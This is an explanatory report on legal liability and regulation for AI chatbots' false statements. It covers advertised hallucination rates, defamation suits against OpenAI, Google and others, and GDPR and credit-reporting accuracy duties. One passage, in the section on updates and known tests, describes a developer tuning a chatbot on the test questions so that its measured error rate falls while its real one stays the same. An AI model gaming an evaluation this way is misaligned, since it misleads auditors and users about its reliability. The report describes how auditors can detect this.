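Very low error rates are the hardest to prove, and in 2024 advertising such rates led to a settlement in Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's press release (2024). Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (the same proportion), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

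Paxton alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. He gave no error rate of his own in the announcement. Pieces agreed to disclose truthfully how accurate its products are and how it defines the metrics it advertises, and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court ruled on the dispute.

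If the advertised rate referred to summaries, then to support it Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If errors occurred at the advertised rate, an automated checker that wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every real error.

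The announcement also leaves unclear whether the rate was per summary or, for example, per claim. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate was per claim and each summary contained 20 claims, it would mean about 1,080. A hospital also needs to know which errors count as severe, because a summary could leave out an allergy or merely give the wrong ward. Pieces could answer both questions by disclosing its definitions, and the attorney general would not have to measure anything.

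### Workado and the reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, approaches advertised numbers differently. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies such a basis, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. If an advertisement refers to a certain level of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser needs at least that level. Otherwise, the FTC considers factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable.

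A company that invents a figure breaks this rule even if the figure later proves correct, although the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. The agency can ask what evidence the company had on the day the advertisement appeared, without having to find out the true error rate. The law firm Kelley Drye, in its *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, advises advertisers to fit their tests to the specific claim and to look for results statistically significant at the 95% level.

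The FTC applied the rule in 2025 to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and made it freely available. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text.

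Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mix of human and AI text of that kind, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had run no tests of its own on such writing. The students had published these results, so anyone comparing them with the advertisement could see the mismatch.

The case also shows how easily a measurement can be misdescribed. When the FTC announced the settlement, it called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text. In the complaint, that figure is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and accuracy also depends on how it classifies human writing. On an equal mix of AI and human texts, a detector that catches 53.2% of the AI texts and correctly clears 95.8% of the human ones is 74.5% accurate. Regulators that police numerical claims need to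 define them as carefully as companies should.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits it from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection tools without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. A company under such an order cannot lawfully run 14 tests and discard the results of 13. Each violation could cost up to $53,088.

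Two advocacy groups also asked for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already protected consumers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had also described a requirement to publish a summary of the evidence for each claim, but the final order does not include it. Workado's customers must therefore trust the FTC to inspect the files, whereas Pieces has to explain its metrics to its customers.

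Workado was an easy case because the students knew whether a person or a machine had written each text in their tests. To judge claims about the pharmacy's chatbot, the FTC would first have to ask which drug reference the company had used and how it had counted claims.

### Updates and known tests

An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. The pharmacy's developer may replace the model next month, or the pharmacy may change its instructions or drug database, and any of these changes could raise the error rate. The Workado order deals with this by requiring the company to have sufficiently recent evidence each time it repeats a claim. An AI company bound by similar terms could not advertise last year's error rate for this year's model unless it could show that the old result still applied.

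Repeating the old test after each update is easy, but it lets the developer train the model on the test questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and the developer trains it on the correct answers to those 50. Its error rate on the test falls from 5% to zero, but its error rate on new questions may still be close to 5%. The Workado order requires the company to document how it keeps training data separate from test data, which would help expose this problem. An auditor can also detect it by mixing old questions with new ones and comparing the error rates on the two sets.

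Secret questions make such tuning harder, but they also prevent a company from challenging a faulty answer key. One solution is to draw fresh questions after the developer has finalized the version to be tested, publish them with the results, and never use them for enforcement again. The developer could then dispute individual labels, much as the verifiers did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, who number each revision of their answer key and tie every score to one version. A legal audit would need the same system so that a later correction does not quietly turn last year's pass into a failure.

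### What an audit can support

A careful audit could support a statement like this: "On questions about combining two prescription medicines, sampled from customers' conversations in March, version 3 of the chatbot contradicted the official product information of March 1 in fewer than 1% of its answers, with 95% confidence." If another auditor repeated the test and got a different result, both sides would know what they disagreed about. A law that requires only "appropriate" accuracy, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, leaves someone else to supply these details.

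The audit would not show that the chatbot is truthful in general, because nobody can draw a representative sample of every question people might ask, and many questions have no reference source. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that accuracy is a meaningful benchmark for factual queries but not for advice about a marriage or a judgment on a contested historical question. He would have the FTC focus on what it can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

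A company that publishes an error rate needs evidence for it, and risks an investigation if the rate is wrong. Sayyed considers a slogan such as "truth-seeking AI companion" the kind of vague boast that US advertising law generally ignores. A company that avoids numbers may therefore run less legal risk than one that tries to measure its errors.

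## When have courts held anyone liable for a chatbot's false statement?

To decide whether a single answer was false, a court needs only a record of the answer and a reference source, not an error rate. But proving the answer false is rarely enough to win. Depending on the claim, the plaintiff may also have to show that a reader would take the statement as fact, that the company was at fault, or that someone relied on the answer and suffered a loss as a result.

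By December 2026, OpenAI had won the best-known American case, and a Canadian airline had lost a much smaller one in a small-claims tribunal. German courts had ordered xAI and Google to stop publishing specific false statements, and several large American claims were pending. The other rulings come from trial courts, so a higher court could still reject the reasoning in any of these decisions.

### Walters v. OpenAI

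In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington State for harassing it over its political views. Riehl, who already had a copy of the complaint, pasted parts of it into ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document, and it replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.

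Riehl kept trying the link, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary saying that the complaint accused the foundation's treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzling its money. Walters was a radio host, not the treasurer, and the complaint contained no such accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, well before the lawsuit began. Within about 90 minutes, Riehl had worked out that the accusation was invented.

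Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial because the evidence cannot support the claim. She gave three independent grounds.

The first concerned how a reader would understand the statement. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts about the person. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link, and OpenAI's terms of use warned that answers might be inaccurate. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he admitted that he had not believed the accusation.

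The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Negligence in defamation law means falling short of what a reasonable publisher of similar skill and experience would do, and Walters presented no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it produced false statements. Cason rejected this argument because accepting it would impose strict liability.

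Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he also had to prove what US courts call "actual malice", as public officials must. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that knowing ChatGPT can make mistakes did not meet this standard. Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular answer would probably be false. Developers do not normally read answers before users do, so a false statement will almost never meet that test the first time a chatbot produces it.

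The third ground was lack of harm. Walters testified that the answer had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. Courts sometimes presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his testimony rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction first, and he never did.

Among its broader defenses, OpenAI also suggested that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. If a court accepted this, almost no chatbot's answer could be defamatory. But how software produces a sentence doesn't determine what the sentence means to a reader. Someone who reads that a named man embezzled money learns nothing about the probabilities behind the words. Cason's ruling rests on what Riehl knew and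 the warnings he had received.

### Would a warning excuse anything?

Nearly every chatbot carries a notice that it makes mistakes. Eric Goldman observes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such notices defeat liability, lawsuits over chatbots' false statements are pointless. For example, a pharmacy whose chatbot falsely accused a local doctor of poisoning patients could avoid liability by pointing to a notice in small print.

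*Walters* does not go that far. Riehl had the real complaint on his desk, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the linked copy. A patient who asks about a doctor has no such document or specific warning. She can learn from a general notice that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. Under defamation law, the words "in my opinion" do not protect a factual accusation, and a standing notice is even further removed from the accusation.

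AEI defends the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. A newspaper that printed the accusation without checking it would be easier to sue than OpenAI. But a careless developer with the same warnings and the same skeptical reader would also have won on the court's first ground. The incentive to reduce errors comes from the second ground, and only if the plaintiff can show what reasonable care looks like.

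That may be difficult when the defendant sets the standard. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI, as the market leader, will probably always meet an industry standard that it largely defines, while smaller companies may not. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a particular precaution was available and affordable. In Riehl's case, one possible precaution was to make ChatGPT keep refusing to summarize a document it could not open. Walters offered no evidence on that or any other precaution.

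Warnings may also lose force as chatbots improve. According to the British media law blog Inforrm, people who trust AI are more likely to take its answers as fact, whatever the warning says. On that view, a warning gives a company less protection if its chatbot is reliable, because users have good reason to believe the answers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could travel at the ordinary price and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied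 afterward and was refused.

He brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. This requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

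Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have read the linked page. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer was easy to check because it was about Air Canada's own policy, which the airline had written and published and could connect to its chatbot. Nobody had to weigh conflicting studies or find a witness. Moffatt's screenshot preserved the answer, and the difference between two fares made his loss simple to measure. The case would look much the same if the pharmacy's chatbot misstated the pharmacy's refund policy. But if it gave wrong advice about two medicines, the customer would also need medical evidence about the combination and what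 caused her illness.

Unlike Riehl, Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and acted on it. He had also bought his ticket from the company that ran the chatbot. The ruling therefore supports holding operators responsible for what their chatbots tell customers about the operators' services. It does not establish that the software's developer would be liable or bind other courts. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Rivers's reasoning does not depend on how the software produced the answer.

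### Lawsuits after a complaint to the company

A person who has already told the company about a falsehood has a better chance of proving fault. Several American cases now test this argument.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. He later dropped the case, as Leonard (2026) reports in *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*. He and Meta had settled, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. No court decided whether Meta was liable.

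Starbuck's case against Google, which has gone further, concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between August and October 2025, including claims that he had a criminal record, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist and had shot a man in the leg. Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements or that Google acted with actual malice. It did not argue that any of the statements were true. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

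Adams decided only that Starbuck's claim could possibly succeed if his allegations are true, which is all a Delaware court asks at this stage. She did not find that Google defamed him. Google relied on *Walters*, but Cason decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams did not yet know what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

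Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice is two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible for the software might have received them and done nothing. Starbuck will have to prove this, because actual malice must exist in the mind of a person responsible for the publication, not in the company as a whole. Google objected that the letters went to lawyers rather than engineers, but Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the outputs.

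Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. Google replied that he could not accuse its chatbot of constantly making things up and then rely on its admissions. Adams let the allegations stand because they might be true. But a language model has no record of other users' conversations unless the surrounding software supplies one, so the chatbot may have invented the number, as it did the ex-wife. Google's logs would be far better evidence.

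James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia. According to Keene, the Wikipedia article contains no such claim, so the statement would be ungrounded as well as false. Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison, as dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*, and the software may have confused the two men.

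Google argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and that a notice warned of mistakes. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed because the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared. Keene must also prove actual malice. He alleges that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that in June 2026 an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence. Other overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". If the Illinois court follows Cason and asks what Google knew about each statement, his 2025 complaint about the life sentence claim may not prove that Google knew the later accusations were false.

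Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, may have the strongest evidence of harm. According to its complaint, as described in Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a Google AI tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and customers then canceled contracts. The company wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. If the state court decides that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company may need to prove only negligence.

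Harm is hard to prove when each user receives a different answer. In England, a person suing for defamation must show serious harm to their reputation, and Inforrm doubts that someone in Walters's position could do so if the only reader did not believe the statement. Serious harm may be easier to show when a false overview appears for thousands of searches, but the person suing still needs evidence that others saw it.

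### German orders to stop

German courts have moved faster, partly because the people suing asked for injunctions rather than compensation. An injunction orders a company to stop making a statement. Under German law, a person can generally obtain one without proving that the company was at fault, while compensation usually requires intent or negligence.

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok posts public replies on the social network X. A Grok post had falsely stated that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. The court prohibited xAI from spreading the claim through Grok's account. The court had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

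The Munich Regional Court went further in May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction against Google and held it directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word "scam" to the names of two related publishers. Users who accepted the suggestion received an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publishers' "dubious business practices", such as subscription traps. The software had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of liability more remarkable than the falsehood.

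Search engines usually have some protection because they link to pages that other people wrote. The Munich court decided that the overview made "independent, new, and substantive statements," as ASIS International reports. None of the linked websites had accused these publishers, so asking a website to correct its page would not have solved the problem, and only Google could correct the overview. The court issued the injunction even though the overview came with a notice telling users to verify its contents. Google has objected to the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

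The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with another German decision and concluded that liability depends largely on whether users understand an output as the provider's own statement. If they do, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text. A search overview that only quoted and linked to a named article might therefore receive more protection than one that combined five articles into a new accusation.

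An injunction suits a person who mainly wants a false statement removed. It does not repay lost income, so an order against the false statement about the attorney general would not compensate Wolf River for its lost contracts. An injunction also covers a particular claim, and a language model can produce a different false claim the next day.

### When wrong information injures someone

People injured by a chatbot could also sue under product liability law. This liability is strict, so the pharmacy's customer would not have to prove negligence, which Walters had difficulty doing. But courts have been reluctant to treat wrong information as a defective product.

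The leading European case is *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the 1985 product liability directive covered defects in physical goods and the advice was not part of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The publisher could still be liable under national laws that require fault.

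A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and the old rules continue to cover earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. Its recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, add that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

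A chatbot does not fit clearly into either of these categories. Its developer could argue that a wrong answer about two medicines is information, like the horseradish column. The injured customer could reply that producing answers is what the software does, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink work equally well whatever the article recommends. Her argument is strongest if the software malfunctioned, for example by retrieving the correct entry from a drug database and reversing its meaning. It is weaker if the software accurately repeated an error in a medical textbook. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

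Even if read generously, the directive would exclude most of the people in these cases. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither Wolf River nor Moffatt could use it.

The directive makes proof easier in the cases it does cover. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The recitals also say that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A pharmacy chatbot's warning would therefore count for less than OpenAI's did in *Walters*.

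American courts are making a similar distinction between a product and its content. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect and other claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. The case was not about false statements, but a similar distinction would matter to someone injured by a wrong medical answer.

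### Would a refusal or a hedge have helped?

The table compares the main cases. The truth was usually easy to establish because most of the false statements were about a document, a policy or an event that never happened.

| Case | Status in December 2026 | What the answer conflicted with | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment for OpenAI | The court complaint | Negligence, or actual malice for a public figure |
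| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Award against the airline | The airline's own policy | Lack of reasonable care |
| *Campact v. xAI* | Preliminary injunction | The source of Campact's funding | None for an injunction |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Interim injunction, which Google disputes | The publishers' actual conduct | None for an injunction |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Pending | Starbuck's actual history, which Google does not dispute | Actual malice |
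| *Keene v. Google* | Pending | Keene's actual history and, he alleges, the Wikipedia article | Actual malice |
| Wolf River v. Google | Pending | The absence of any such lawsuit by the attorney general | Not yet decided |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Settled | Starbuck's actual whereabouts on January 6 | No ruling |

A refusal would have prevented all of these disputes, and in two of them it would also have been the better answer. ChatGPT had no access to the document Riehl wanted summarized, and correctly said so in its first reply. Air Canada's chatbot could have sent Moffatt to the bereavement page without describing the policy. But if Google blocked overviews for every search that combined a company's name with "scam", it would protect the Munich publishers but also hide warnings about real fraud.

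Hedging would have helped less. Nine of the 22 statements about Starbuck reported accusations against him, as did the statement about Walters, but reporting an accusation is no protection when nobody made it. Saying "you may be able to apply afterward" would not necessarily have saved Air Canada either, since a misleading statement can be enough for negligent misrepresentation and the airline's policy allowed no exception. A specific warning, such as "I could not open this document", gives a reader a reason to disbelieve the answer that follows, but a chatbot that can produce that warning can also leave out the answer.

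## What do existing accuracy duties require of system operators?

Lawsuits usually begin after a false statement has caused trouble, but three existing laws also impose accuracy duties on organizations beforehand. None of them creates a general duty to tell the truth. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the reports that credit bureaus and similar agencies sell to lenders, employers and landlords. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will cover AI systems in uses that the EU considers high-risk, such as hiring.

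| | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date" | "Reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | "An appropriate level of accuracy" |
| Reference source | The facts about the person, in light of the purpose of the data | Records from lenders, courts and other suppliers | Test data and metrics that the provider chooses, perhaps guided by a technical standard |
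| Required effort | "Every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors | Reasonable procedures, plus an investigation of each dispute | Design and testing that suit the system's purpose |
| Remedy | Correction, erasure, fines, compensation | Correction or deletion, damages | Orders to repair or withdraw the system, fines |
| Silence | Usually satisfies the accuracy duty | Often required when nobody can verify an entry | Not mentioned, so its effect depends on the metric |

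### Accurate for what purpose?

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must erase or correct data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Article 16 gives the person described a right to have errors corrected, normally within a month. Unlike someone suing for defamation, that person does not have to show that anyone else saw the falsehood.

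Under data protection law, whether personal data are accurate can depend on the purpose for which they were collected. In *Nowak v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The EU Court of Justice held that the script was his personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers. The purpose of the script was to record what he knew on the day, and his wrong answers recorded that accurately.

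A chatbot developer could try a similar argument. If ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, an invented birthday might serve that purpose. A task force set up by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered this problem in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The task force accepted that the purpose of OpenAI's training is not to provide accurate information (Chiara, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, 2025). But it also thought users were likely to take the answers as accurate, whether or not they are.

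The EDPB's ChatGPT task force wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that the text may be "biased or made up", according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It added that such notices are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). That position is much less favorable to developers than *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the warnings helped OpenAI win. However, the task force's views were only preliminary, and it did not say which measures would be sufficient.

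Britain kept the accuracy principle after leaving the EU. AI guidance from its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from "statistical accuracy", meaning how often an AI system gives the right answer. A system can make mistakes and still comply, as long as the organization records its outputs as predictions, not facts.

Suppose a bank's system gives a customer an 80% chance of repaying a loan, and she doesn't repay it. The bank's record of the prediction is still accurate. If the file says she has already missed a payment when she has not, the record is wrong, and the system's accuracy about other customers does not excuse the error. Chatbots make it harder to separate predictions from statements of fact because they predict text but usually present the result as fact. In its later work on generative AI, the regulator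 says the accuracy required depends on how a tool is used. A tool that invents plots for a game does not have to be accurate, but one that summarizes customers' complaints does.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test these rules. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date. The group also objected that ChatGPT guessed instead of telling users that it lacked the information (noyb, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, 2024).

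The second complaint concerned a false claim of murder. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen had never been accused of a crime, but the answer was correct that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim. He complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

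The evidence comes from one conversation. Reporters at The Decoder could not reproduce the claims with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that the answer could appear in other accounts, but did not share evidence of this. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's statement that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI has kept that version, an investigator could learn more by asking it the question several hundred times.

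Whether the GDPR covers such an answer is also disputed. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) argues that an invented statement about a real person may be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, readers know that the murders are invented. The answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" reads like a biography, so the argument for applying the GDPR to it is much stronger.

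Neither complaint has produced a decision. Austria's authority tried to settle Schrems's case, then concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows the case still pending in the fall of 2026. Holmen's complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

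Ireland has both cases because of the "one-stop shop" rule. When a company's use of data affects people in several European countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly handles sales and has no real control over the model.

### Why blocking a name is not a correction

According to noyb, OpenAI told Schrems that it could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but that this would filter out all information about him. A name block is usually separate software that stops the reply if it finds a certain string of characters in the question or the answer, so the model itself does not change.

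In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had told users that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had reported bribery by others. The block stopped the accusation, but it also prevented ChatGPT from explaining what Hood had really done or naming anyone else called Brian Hood. The block did not apply to software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, and a question that described Hood without naming him might still have produced the false accusation.

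A correction would replace "Hood went to prison for bribery" with "Hood reported the bribery". A block is closer to erasure, which is a separate right under the GDPR. According to GRIP, the task force noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when correction is not technically feasible. A private person like Holmen may prefer that the model give no answer at all, but a mayor or a doctor can be harmed by disappearing from a widely used source of information.

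A narrower solution is for ChatGPT to say it doesn't know Schrems's date of birth but still answer other questions about him. This would have met noyb's original objection to guessing. It is harder to build than a name block because the software has to recognize requests for the date in any wording, including indirect ones such as "How old was Schrems when he founded noyb?"

Web access worked better for Holmen than a block. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT now searches the web when asked who someone is, and that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. noyb still worries that the false information may remain in the model, and argues that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to data that others see.

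That worry may be justified, but a language model has no file on Holmen that an engineer could edit. Jansen points out that a model generates such falsehoods instead of copying them from its training data, so that data may contain no false sentence to delete. Data protection authorities also disagree about whether models store personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that language models do not, while the EDPB concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, the duty to correct applies to the answers but not to the model. A product that always searched the web before describing a person could then comply even if its model would falsely describe that person as a murderer without the search.

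### What happened to Italy's fine

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. The grounds included a data leak that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante, the legal basis for training, unclear privacy information and the lack of age checks. Inaccuracy was not one of them. The Garante considered the accuracy principle, but classified the accuracy breach as ongoing when OpenAI acquired a recognized European establishment in February 2024. It therefore sent that part of the case to Ireland, as Chiara reports.

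In March 2026, a Rome court annulled the Garante's fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024. The court rejected this distinction between finished and continuing breaches. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority unless the original authority has already made its final decision, and the Garante did not decide until nine months after Ireland took over.

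The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. According to PPC Land (2026), other European authorities with open investigations had already transferred their files to Ireland. The page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now carries only a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the decision because of the judgment. The Irish authority therefore has the accuracy part of the Italian case as well as noyb's two complaints.

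### Credit reports and the right to dispute them

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers a narrower subject and sets out a much more detailed procedure. A consumer reporting agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a report about someone. An agency can report a nonexistent debt without breaking this rule if its procedures were reasonable. But if an affordable check would have caught the error, the agency may have to pay damages.

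The Act also helps people find and correct mistakes. A lender that refuses someone credit because of a report must tell the applicant and name the agency. The applicant can get a free copy of the file and dispute an entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must pass the dispute on to whoever supplied the information. It must correct or delete an entry that proves wrong or that nobody can verify, and take steps to stop deleted material from reappearing. If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the applicant can add a short statement to the file.

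A person can recover losses that an agency caused through negligence. For willful violations, a court can instead award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of a specific loss, and can add punitive damages.

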